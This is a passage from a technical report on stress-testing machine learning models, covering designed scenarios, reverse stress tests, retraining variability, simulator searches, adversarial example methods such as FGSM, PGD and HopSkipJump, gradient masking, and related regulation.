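Suppose a bank wants to know how the credit-default model with 23 inputs would respond to a recession. Changing one input at a time is a poor imitation of a recession, which changes several together. A simple invented scenario changes three of them for each real customer:

1. Cut the latest payment by a chosen percentage, which is the severity.
2. Add the shortfall to the latest bill, because unpaid money stays on the account.
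3. If the new payment is below the required minimum, make the latest repayment status one month worse.
4. Leave everything else alone, including age and credit limit, and score the altered row.

The second and third steps keep the row plausible. The bank repeats the procedure at several severities and might get these invented results:

| Cut in latest payment | Average prediction, all customers | Customer A | Customer B |
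|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 per cent | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 20 per cent | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 30 per cent | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The bank could require that no prediction falls as the cut gets deeper and that none changes by more than 0.1 from one severity to the next. Customer A passes both tests and customer B fails both. B's sudden rise could still be right if the 20 per cent cut takes the payment below the minimum and puts B in arrears. But at 30 per cent B is still in arrears and owes more, so if larger arrears never make default less likely, at least one of the last two predictions is wrong.

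The average hides this because it rises steadily. A test at 30 per cent alone would also miss it, since B's prediction there is only 0.04 above its starting value. A search for glitches could miss it too, because a glitch involves one feature and this scenario changes three.

The scenario tests how the model's predictions change with its inputs. The averages in the table are not a forecast of defaults in a recession, because the model learned how payments relate to default in the months its training data cover, and that relationship may change when many people lose their jobs at once. To test the model's forecasts for a recession, the bank would need records from a real downturn.

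### Starting from a bad outcome

A designer who doesn't know which scenarios to test can start from a failure and identify the circumstances in which it might occur. ACT Wiki's *Reverse stress test*, an entry in a reference work for corporate treasurers, describes this method for the failure of a business. Many circumstances can usually lead to the same failure, so the designer needs a rule for choosing among them.

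Pesenti, Millossovich and Tsanakas (2019), in *Reverse sensitivity testing*, choose the smallest change to the distribution of the inputs. The analyst simulates many rows from a baseline distribution $P$ and runs the model on each. She specifies a worse distribution of outputs, then looks for the input distribution $Q$ that produces it while staying as close as possible to $P$. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If row $j$ has weight $p_j$ under $P$ and $q_j$ under $Q$, this is

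$$D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_j q_j \ln\frac{q_j}{p_j},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

If the analyst only wants to raise the probability of a bad outcome from $p$ to $\alpha$, she multiplies the weight of every row with that outcome by $\alpha/p$ and the weight of every other row by $(1-\alpha)/(1-p)$. Rows within each group keep their relative weights, because any uneven change would increase the divergence without helping to meet the target. Pesenti and colleagues note that other divergences in the same family give the same answer for this kind of target.

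In the credit example, suppose the model refuses 20 per cent of simulated customers and the analyst asks what would raise this to 30 per cent. Each refused row gets 1.5 times its old weight and each accepted row 0.875 times, which gives a divergence of 0.028. If 60 per cent of refused customers and 5 per cent of accepted ones are at least two months late, the share of late customers goes from 16 per cent to 21.5 per cent. If age has the same distribution in both groups, it doesn't change at all. The least-changed route to more refusals therefore involves more late payers but not older or younger customers. (The shift in each input's distribution is $\alpha - p$ times the difference between the groups that Monte Carlo filtering measures, so ranking the inputs by their largest shift gives the same order.)

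The method also handles targets that risk managers use, such as Value-at-Risk, a loss that only a stated share of outcomes should exceed. Pesenti and colleagues illustrate this with an invented insurer that has two lines of business, with average losses of 150 and 200, and a reinsurer that may fail to pay. They simulated 100,000 scenarios and set a target 10 per cent above the 90th-percentile loss. The method gives all scenarios at or above the new level the same higher weight and the rest a lower one, without rerunning the loss model.

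*Stressing Dynamic Loss Models* (Kroell, Pesenti and Jaimungal, 2022) extends the approach to losses that arrive over time. In the stressed model, the rate and size of losses depend on the date and on what has happened so far, though neither did in the baseline. *Robust Stochastic Outperformance under Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity* (2025) applies the stress to the whole distribution of outcomes instead of a single risk figure.

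Reweighting changes how often each row occurs but not its prediction, so it cannot reveal a swing that is absent from the simulated rows. An analyst can still use it to study swings she has found. She can take the change in prediction between paired rows as the output, as in Monte Carlo filtering, and find the smallest shift in the customer mix that would double the share of pairs with large changes.

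### Graded corruptions and retrained models

For images, severity can simply be the amount of blur. The best-known collection of such tests is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. It applies artificial corruptions such as pixelation, motion blur and simulated snow to the ImageNet validation photographs, each at five levels of intensity. Analysts usually report accuracy for each corruption and level. To measure instability, they can also count how often the predicted label differs between a corrupted image and its original, since accuracy stays the same if one prediction becomes wrong and another becomes right. The comparison of methods on the same model covers whether good results on these tests go with a large adversarial distance.

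D'Amour and colleagues used ImageNet-C to study differences between retrained models. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and other random choices in training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that other researchers had pre-trained on 300 million images, varying the seed and how the initial weights were set. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The corruptions are at the highest severity level. ObjectNet is a separate collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

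| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The fall in the averages shows that these models are bad at pixelated images. The evidence of underspecification is the spread between copies of the same model, given in brackets. For ResNet-50, this spread is about 24 times larger on pixelated images than on ordinary ones. The limited number of test images can't explain this, because with 50,000 images and independent errors the standard deviation would be at most about 0.2 points. The spread for brightness is 0.2 or 0.3 points, which is not much larger. The evidence for underspecification is therefore very strong for some corruptions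 and weak for others.

Accuracy on ordinary images was also little help in choosing the best copy, because it correlated only weakly, if at all, with accuracy on each corruption. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary images and 51 per cent of ObjectNet images. A perturbation test on a single copy cannot detect such disagreement.

The medical results in the same work are less clear-cut. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. There were only 287 images from the unfamiliar camera and 3,712 in the ordinary set, but a statistical test that allowed for the sizes gave a p-value of 0.007. Ten copies of a skin-condition model varied noticeably in accuracy for some skin types, but the variation was more than chance would easily explain for only one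 of the four types tested, with a p-value of 0.03. Four independent tests would give at least one result this low by chance about 11 per cent of the time, and D'Amour and colleagues describe these results as exploratory.

Later work has separated real differences in accuracy between retrained models from chance differences on a particular test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times. The copies' test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. If each copy made its errors independently on each image, the standard deviation would be 0.145 points, so nearly all the variation was due to chance on particular images. Subtracting the variance due to chance left an estimated standard deviation of 0.033 points in accuracy on new images of the same kind.

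Jordan then trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and applied the same correction. The real standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary images but 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes. This supports the main claim about underspecification with a better method and many more models, and it shows that developers should not choose a seed by its ordinary test accuracy. Jordan does not explain why the differences are larger on shifted data.

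Models of tabular data may vary less. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) retrained five models on three data sets with new seeds. The confidence intervals for accuracy overlapped in all but a few cases, on both ordinary and shifted data. But the check was small, with 45 training runs in all, and intervals can overlap even when accuracy differs slightly. Accuracy can also stay the same while many individual predictions change.

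In medical imaging, variation between random seeds is large enough to affect which method looks best. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, gathered standard deviations between 0.2 and 2.4 points from earlier studies and used 1 point in a simulation. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a measured lead of 1 point would be in the wrong direction about 24 per cent of the time, even with an unlimited number of test patients. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that a lead usually has to exceed 3 points to be convincing, but warn that their estimates come from small data sets and may be too high for large ones.

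Pias and colleagues ran contrastive stress tests when they changed the vital signs in intensive care patients' data to dangerous values. Changing the random seed used in training can change how an image model performs on stress tests, so a hospital would be wise to repeat such a test whenever it retrains a model, even if the accuracy stays the same.

### Scenarios from a simulator

Writing scenarios by hand gets difficult when a condition has many parts. The position of a face in a photograph, for instance, involves the angle of the head, the camera and the light. A designer can instead build a simulator with a setting for each part and have a computer search for values that make the model fail. This combines a designed test with a free search, because the designer still chooses what can vary.

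Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021), in *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, do this for networks that judge whether two images show the same person. Their simulator draws artificial heads from numbers that control shape, skin texture, expression, pose and lighting. The search goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of settings from a normal distribution.
2. For each, render two images of the same artificial person.
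3. Run the network on each pair and measure how wrong it is.
4. If it fails to match any pair, stop and return the settings for that pair.
5. Otherwise, move the centre of the distribution towards the settings with the largest errors, and start again.

They then explore around each failure by laying a grid over the settings and testing the failing point's neighbours. They keep the neighbours that also fail and test the neighbours of those. This gives a connected region of failures, which is more useful than a single point because a user can learn which combinations of angle and light to avoid.

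A failure on artificial faces might only reflect something odd about how the images were made. To check this, Ruiz and colleagues deliberately weakened two networks by removing training photographs of faces turned well to one side, a different side for each network. This took out roughly one photograph in ten. They then tested the networks on 25 artificial people at many angles. Each network fell furthest behind a normal one at the angles missing from its training. This is good evidence that a simulator can reveal a real gap in training. But the researchers already knew the gap, and the angle of a head is probably one of the easier things to simulate accurately. They acknowledge that simulated and real images generally differ.

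Another approach trains a network to generate the test images. *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2024) describes GASTeN, which extends the generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one makes images and the other tries to distinguish them from real ones. GASTeN trains the first network to make images that look realistic and that a given classifier labels with low confidence. Such images lie near the classifier's decision boundary. A person might also find them ambiguous, so the classifier's low confidence isn't necessarily a fault. The images are most useful if people label them first and the analyst keeps those whose label is obvious.

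Inácio and colleagues study forecasting models. They use "stress" to mean a model's bad behaviour, such as unusually large errors, whereas this report uses it to mean the condition the model faces. They describe each past time series by 42 statistics, such as its trend, and train a second model to predict which series the forecasting model will get badly wrong. They report that this method identified conditions that lead to large errors on three collections with 49,794 series in total. Designers can use the method to find scenarios they had not considered, but the second model learns only from errors that have already occurred or from artificial examples based on them.

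Adaptive stress testing extends the simulator search to systems that act over many steps. Engineers developed it to test aircraft collision avoidance systems. At each step, the search chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a movement of the other aircraft, and the simulator calculates what happens next. The score for a complete run includes a large bonus if the system fails and a penalty for every unlikely disturbance, so the search tends to find the most probable failures.

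The penalty strongly affects which failures rank highest. Suppose the disturbances are independent and normally distributed, and the system fails if they add up to six standard deviations over nine steps. A disturbance of $z$ standard deviations has a penalty of $z^2/2$. A run with a single disturbance of six standard deviations has a penalty of 18, while a run with nine disturbances of two thirds of a standard deviation has a total penalty of 2. The second run is about $e^{16}$, or nine million, times more likely. Each of its disturbances is ordinary, so a test that examined one step at a time would probably pass the system.

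### Conditions nobody thought of

The main objection to designed scenarios is that they can find only the failures their designers imagined. Hall found his credit model's problem with missing values only because he thought to blank out a field. A simulator is still limited by the settings its designers included. If a face simulator has no setting for glasses, searching its settings won't find a failure that glasses cause. Reverse stress tests are limited too, since they can only reweight rows from the baseline simulation.

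Defenders of designed tests reply that the failures these tests do find correspond to real conditions. A hospital that learns its model is unreliable with one type of camera can stop using that camera, and it can calculate how much the problem raises its overall error rate. If 3 per cent of its images come from the camera and the error rate for these is 20 per cent instead of 10, the increase is 0.3 percentage points. The hospital can't do this calculation for an adversarial example made of tiny changes to thousands of pixels, because nobody knows how often it would occur without an attacker.

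This reply is persuasive as long as the test condition resembles the real one. Results can depend heavily on which condition is chosen. For ResNet-50, the spread between copies grew about 24-fold on artificially pixelated images but only about twofold on ObjectNet's real photographs. The reply also concerns only the value of failures that a test has found. It does not show that a model which passes is safe under conditions or severities that were not tested.

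### What regulators require

The main laws and supervisory guidance leave some of these choices to banks and developers. In 2011, American bank supervisors told banks to check that small changes in a model's inputs had effects within an expected range. They treated unexpectedly large effects as a possible sign of an unstable model, and recommended tests with extreme values. Three federal agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. In *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve says it expects the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 text on how examiners should assess credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

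The new guidance has little legal force. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the agencies as saying that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise banks for non-compliance. KPMG (2026) adds that supervisors may still criticise a bank if poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance covers ordinary machine learning models, such as the credit model in this section, but Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that it excludes generative AI and AI agents. The agencies plan to ask for information about those separately.

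Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will set binding requirements for high-risk systems, including many medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

Article 15 requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It does not specify which scenarios to test, how severe they should be or what counts as a pass. It also requires measures against adversarial examples where appropriate, so a developer who runs only designed scenarios will leave some of the article's requirements untested.

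## Adversarial example search

An adversarial search uses each of the model's outputs to decide which perturbation to try next. Security researchers developed many of the programs for this and call them attacks, but the programs work the same way whoever runs them.

### Two optimisation problems

The analyst can fix the permitted perturbations and look for the most damaging one:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

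Here $L$ is the training penalty, or loss, and $y$ is the true label. Alternatively, she can fix the outcome and look for the smallest perturbation that produces it:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad F(x+\delta) \neq F(x)$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the maximisation and lets every pixel change by up to a budget $\epsilon$. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses the minimisation, whose exact solution is the adversarial distance.

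Practical searches are rarely exact. A search within a budget may miss the largest loss, and a search for the smallest perturbation may return one that is larger than necessary. Both errors make the model look more stable than it is.

The choice of loss function also affects what the search finds. The usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the true class. Suppose one perturbation leaves the true class at 0.40 and two other classes at 0.30 each. The loss is 0.92, but the predicted label is still correct. Another perturbation leaves the true class at 0.45 and a single rival at 0.55, so the predicted label is wrong, but the loss is 0.80. A search for the largest loss would select the first perturbation, even though it does not change the decision.

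### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a search that takes a single step:

1. Run the model on $x$ and compute the loss for the true label.
2. Compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every input, which takes one backward pass through a neural network.
3. Keep only the sign of each derivative.
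4. Add $\epsilon$ to every input with a positive derivative and subtract $\epsilon$ from every input with a negative one.

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y))$$

For a linear score $w \cdot x + b$, this is the best possible perturbation within the budget. It moves every input in the direction that hurts, so the score shifts by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. With $n$ weights of average size $m$, that is $\epsilon m n$. A small colour image has 3,072 numbers. If each weight has size 0.01 and each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by 8/255, the shift is

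$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96 .$$

A score of −0.5 becomes 0.46, which raises the probability from 0.38 to 0.61 if the model converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, typically shifting the score by only 0.017.

With 23 inputs and the same weights, the worst shift would be 0.007, and with 150,528 inputs it would be 47. But this growth depends on the average weight staying the same size as the number of inputs, $n$, increases. If the average weight shrank in proportion to $1/n$, the worst shift would not grow, and if it shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the shift would grow with $\sqrt{n}$.

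Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten threes from sevens. Its error rate rose from 1.6 per cent on ordinary digits to 99 per cent when each pixel was changed by 0.25. People can still read digits altered this much. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4 per cent of its altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

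Training the same kind of network on adversarial images reduced its error rate on such images to 17.9 per cent. Training it on images with random noise of the same size left the rate at 86.2 or 90.4 per cent, depending on the type of noise. Random noise rarely aligns with the network's weights, so it seldom produces a hard training example.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks whose response surfaces consist of linear pieces. If the explanation were right, an image and its altered copy should lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. This is strong evidence against the explanation as Goodfellow and colleagues stated it. Their method can still work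 on such a network if most of the derivatives keep their signs along the path. But the derivatives at the original image may be a poor guide by the end of the step, so there is good reason to take several smaller steps.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent repeats the gradient step and recomputes the derivatives each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\right)$$

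The step size $\alpha$ is usually smaller than the budget $\epsilon$. After each step, the projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the permitted set. If a pixel starts at 100 and can change by 8, its permitted range is 92 to 108, so the projection changes a value of 109 to 108. The analyst runs the search from several random points within the budget and keeps the result with the highest loss.

To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starts for several images. The runs ended at points far apart, but their final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no other gradient-based search would do much better.

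The experiment supports this for the tested networks. It is weaker evidence about searches that use other information, because all 100,000 runs followed gradients. Every run could miss a small region of very high loss if no slope leads into it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such isolated peaks.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (Madry et al., 2017) trained networks on the images that projected gradient descent finds. Its CIFAR-10 classifier kept 46 per cent accuracy, then a record, against the paper's strongest searches, which could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range.

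### Searching with decisions alone

Someone who tests a commercial service may see only the predicted label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, showed that this is enough. Their Boundary Attack starts with a large perturbation that already changes the label, then shrinks it:

1. Draw random pixel values until the model gives the image a different label from the original.
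2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original the same.
3. If the label is still different, take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if its label is still different. Otherwise, go back to the previous one.
5. Repeat, adjusting the step sizes, until further steps towards the original make no progress.

The program adjusts the length of the sideways step by counting how often such steps keep the different label. Near a flat boundary, about half should. If far fewer do, the boundary curves noticeably over that distance and the step is too long.

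Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with three gradient searches. The figures below are typical changes per pixel, as a percentage of the full pixel range. They are the square roots of the median squared changes the researchers reported.

| Search | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 20.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| DeepFool | 6.6 | 0.24 | 0.027 |
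| Carlini and Wagner | 4.7 | 0.27 | 0.047 |
| Boundary Attack | 6.0 | 0.24 | 0.032 |

The Boundary Attack came close to the best gradient search on all three. The one-step method needed perturbations two to four times as long as the best ones, so it would greatly overestimate the adversarial distance.

The disadvantage of the Boundary Attack is the number of times it has to run the model. It learns little from the steps it discards. HopSkipJump, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses every answer to estimate which way the boundary faces:

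1. Start from an image with a different label. Search along the straight line to the original by repeated halving until the image is almost on the boundary.
2. Make many copies of this image, each with a tiny step in a random direction $u_b$, and record $\phi_b = 1$ if the copy has a different label from the original and $\phi_b = -1$ if it has the same one.
3. Average the products $\phi_b u_b$. The sideways parts mostly cancel, and the average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, away from the original's class.
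4. Take a larger step in that direction, halving it if necessary until the label is different.
5. Return to step 1 from the new image.

The average in step 3 works even though each answer is only a plus or a minus. At a flat boundary in $d$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate from $B$ copies and the true direction is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \pi d / 2B}} .$$

For 3,072 inputs and 100 copies this is 0.14, compared with about 0.018 for a typical random direction. With 1,000 copies it rises to 0.41. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts the method to models whose answers vary at random, lists the original settings. In those settings, the number of copies grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the estimates improve as the search gets closer. The halving stops when the remaining gap is $d^{-3/2}$ of the distance to the original, which takes about 18 runs for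 3,072 inputs.

Chen and colleagues prove that, on a smooth boundary and with exact directions, the search settles at a point where the line from the original input meets the boundary at right angles. On a flat boundary, this is the nearest point. A curved boundary can have several such points, and the search may settle at a farther one.

Chen and colleagues report that HopSkipJump needs significantly fewer runs than earlier searches of this kind. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of such methods, describes it as finding smaller perturbations and succeeding more often than the Boundary Attack. *ADBA* (2024) saves further runs by comparing two directions at the same distance. If only one changes the label, that direction is better, and the search doesn't need to locate the boundary exactly in either.

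### Searching tree ensembles

The fast gradient sign method does not work on a tree ensemble. The ensemble's output is constant between split thresholds, so its gradient there is zero and the method returns the original row unchanged.

Searches that use only the model's decisions still work on tree models, but the halving step can miss a narrow range of inputs where the decision changes. Suppose an admissions model accepts grades of 8 and above, and also grades from 5.20 to 5.21. For a rejected student with a grade of 5, the search starts from an accepted grade of 10 and tries the midpoint, 7.5, which the model rejects. It then searches only between 7.5 and 10, settles at 8, and reports a distance of 3, although the decision changes at 5.20, only 0.2 away.

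Another option is to train a neural network to imitate the ensemble, run a gradient search on the imitation, and check whether the examples it finds also work on the ensemble. *Adversarial Examples*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpreting models, describes how researchers attacked commercial image classifiers this way, with up to 84 per cent of their altered images misclassified. The chapter reports that the method also works on decision trees. If the search finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the ensemble is stable, because a smooth imitation may leave out the narrow steps where the ensemble is unstable.

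Other programs use the structure of the trees directly. Each input ends up in one leaf of every tree, and all the inputs that share the same leaves form a box in which the score is constant. In 2020, Chong Zhang, Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh published a search that moves between these boxes. It starts in a box whose decision differs from the original row's, and moves to boxes that are closer to the row and still have the different decision, changing the leaf of one tree at a time. It can stop too early if every closer box with that decision is more than one leaf away. Exact methods avoid this but need more computation, and they are better classed as verification.

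### Keeping a table row possible

An adversarial search on tabular data must leave immutable fields such as age unchanged, keep other fields to plausible values (often whole numbers) and respect the links between fields. The last requirement is the hardest to meet. For example, a loan of 10,000 dollars over 36 months at 1 per cent a month has an instalment of 332.14 dollars. If a search changes only the instalment, lowering it to 300 dollars, the resulting loan cannot exist. A better search varies the amount, rate and term, and recalculates the instalment after each change. Cutting the amount to 9,500 dollars, for example, lowers the instalment to 315.54 dollars. When no simple formula connects the fields, the search can penalise or reject rows that break a rule.

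Gradients become less useful under these restrictions. If a gradient step changes a repayment status from 2 to 1.8, rounding returns it to 2 and the search makes no progress. In 2024, Thibault Simonetto and colleagues presented CAA, which starts with a gradient method designed for constrained tables, then runs an evolutionary search on the rows where the gradient method failed. An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate rows, combines and alters the best ones, and needs no derivatives.

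The tests covered five kinds of neural network on four data sets. CAA was the strongest search in 17 of the 20 combinations. In the most extreme case, accuracy under CAA was 96.1 percentage points lower than under its gradient search alone. An analyst who had run only the gradient search in that case would have called the model robust, although CAA makes it fail on almost every row. The largest gap between CAA and its evolutionary search alone was 21.9 points.

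Some newer tabular models are pre-trained on many tables and read the training rows for a new task as part of their input. Mohamed Djilani and colleagues (2025) found that small changes to test rows also significantly reduced the accuracy of such models on financial, medical and security data. Rows that fooled these models often fooled tree ensembles as well, so one of these models can serve as the imitation in a search for rows that fool a tree ensemble.

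### Recognisable inputs at the boundary

The searches so far look for the shortest route to a different decision, and for images this usually produces a pattern of changes that means nothing to a person. Mimicry, a tool from Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, looks for images on the boundary that are still recognisable. It uses StyleGAN, a network that generates images from a list of settings arranged in layers. The early layers control shape, the middle ones texture and the last ones colour. The search proceeds as follows:

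1. Generate an image of one class, such as a 5, and check that the classifier labels it correctly.
2. Find the class that the classifier considers second most likely, such as a 6, and generate an image of it.
3. Mix the settings of the two images, with a separate weight for each layer.
4. Run the classifier on the mixed image and compare the two highest probabilities.
5. Adjust the weights to bring those probabilities together, while favouring mixtures unlike the earlier ones.

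The search needs the classifier's probabilities but not its gradients. It does not limit how far the result can be from the original image, so it does not estimate the adversarial distance.

Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with Sinvad, an earlier tool that adds random changes to a single layer of settings. Each tool could run the classifier up to 15,000 times per image. Mimicry's images generally brought the classifier's probabilities closer to equal, especially for complicated pictures. About 20 people for each data set said which classes they could see in a sample of the images. The table gives their answers as percentages.

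| Data set | Original class, Mimicry | Second class, Mimicry | Any class, Mimicry | Any class, Sinvad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 46.0 | 42.2 | 96.5 | 79.0 |
| Clothing | 41.7 | 28.0 | 94.4 | 75.7 |
| House numbers | 24.0 | 32.5 | 86.5 | 67.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.0 | 8.9 | 80.3 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 18.8 | 6.4 | 71.1 | 70.7 |

For handwritten digits, people were split almost evenly between the two classes, as the classifier was. That suggests the boundary is in a sensible place, and such an image is not evidence of a fault. For CIFAR-10, people saw the original class five times as often as the second, so more of those images may be real mistakes by the classifier.

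The results on ImageNet were much weaker. Only a quarter of the answers named either of the two intended classes, and Mimicry had almost no advantage over Sinvad in producing recognisable images. The ten classes were fish, sharks, rays and birds, including both electric rays and stingrays, which many people could not tell apart in an ordinary photograph. Mimicry was also slower. It took about 80 seconds per image on the simpler data sets and nearly seven minutes on ImageNet, while Sinvad took under eight seconds on any of them.

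### Counterfactual explanations

A lender who refuses a loan may want to tell the applicant what would have changed the decision. Such a statement is a counterfactual explanation, for instance "the model would have accepted you if your debts had been 2,000 dollars lower". To find one, a program looks for a nearby row $x + r$ with the desired decision $l$. *Adversarial Examples* points out that an early search for adversarial images minimised almost the same function:

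$$L(f(x+r), l) + c\,|r|$$

The constant $c$ sets how much weight the search gives to staying close to the original row, relative to changing the decision. If $c$ is too large, the result stays close but may not change the decision, while a value that is too small changes the decision but may move the row further than necessary.

An applicant needs changes that she can make, preferably to a few fields, and that would make her a better risk, whereas an attacker would rather change the decision without becoming a better risk. For example, if a lower debt figure would change the decision, an applicant can use this as advice and repay some of the money, but entering the lower figure without repaying would be fraud.

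An analyst can therefore use a counterfactual program to look for instability, and should check its explanations for glitches. In the admissions example, the nearest grade at which the model would accept a student with a 5 is 5.20. If she aimed for that grade and got 5.22, the model would reject her. The program should also test grades above the one it recommends to make sure the decision stays the same.

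### When the search fails

If a search finds no adversarial examples, the model may be stable or the search may have been too weak. The best-known reason a search misses adversarial examples is gradient masking, where they exist near the input but the model's gradients do not lead to them.

Masking can occur without any change to the decision boundary. Suppose a classifier turns a score $s$ into a probability $p$ with the logistic function and labels an image positive when $s$ is above zero. For a positive image, the derivative of the loss with respect to $s$ has size $1-p$, which is 0.0067 when $s = 5$. Multiplying every score by 20 leaves every decision the same, but it brings $p$ so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The derivative becomes zero, and the fast gradient sign method returns the original image.

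Brendel and colleagues describe how such effects led to premature claims of robustness. They show that the Boundary Attack defeats defensive distillation, a training method that masks gradients. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

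A badly chosen step size can also hide instability. With a budget of 8/255 per pixel, 20 steps of 0.1/255 move a pixel by at most 2/255, so a search that starts from the original image can use only a quarter of its budget. Steps of 16/255 are too large, because projection then leaves nearly every pixel at one end of its allowed range and the search skips the values in between.

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein assembled AutoAttack in 2020 so that researchers would not have to make these choices. It combines four searches. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, which deals with the masking described above. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth makes random changes to square patches and needs only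 the model's scores. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, all but one had lower accuracy than originally reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

A fixed set of searches can miss adversarial examples, especially if the developer designed the model with those searches in mind. Raising the budget to half of the pixel range can reveal this. Every image can then become the same uniform grey, so the true accuracy of a classifier with ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10 per cent. If the measured accuracy is higher, the search has missed adversarial examples.

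Robust accuracy has risen slowly since the 46 per cent of 2017. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 per cent on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with the same budget of 8/255 and a model whose ordinary accuracy was about 94 per cent. On ImageNet, the best models of that time reached about 60 per cent with half that budget. Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the altered CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their model. They estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90 per cent because some of the images no longer showed their original class, the same problem that Tramèr and colleagues found with handwritten digits. Part of the model's measured failure comes from this problem, and the remaining gap to human accuracy is about 16 points.

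### Searching without an attacker

Critics of worst-case testing say that it answers a question few organisations need to ask. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make the economic case. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that come from attackers, and $z$ the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If every error costs the same, and training costs nothing extra, a robust model pays for itself only when

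$$z < pA .$$

If accuracy is 95 per cent and attackers supply 1 per cent of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy and still be worth using. It also costs more to train, which lowers this limit.

The conclusion depends heavily on equal costs. Raff and colleagues note that an attacker may move a fraudulent loan abroad, where the lender can't recover it. If an attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error, their model gives a limit of

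$$z < \frac{kpA}{1-p+kp} .$$

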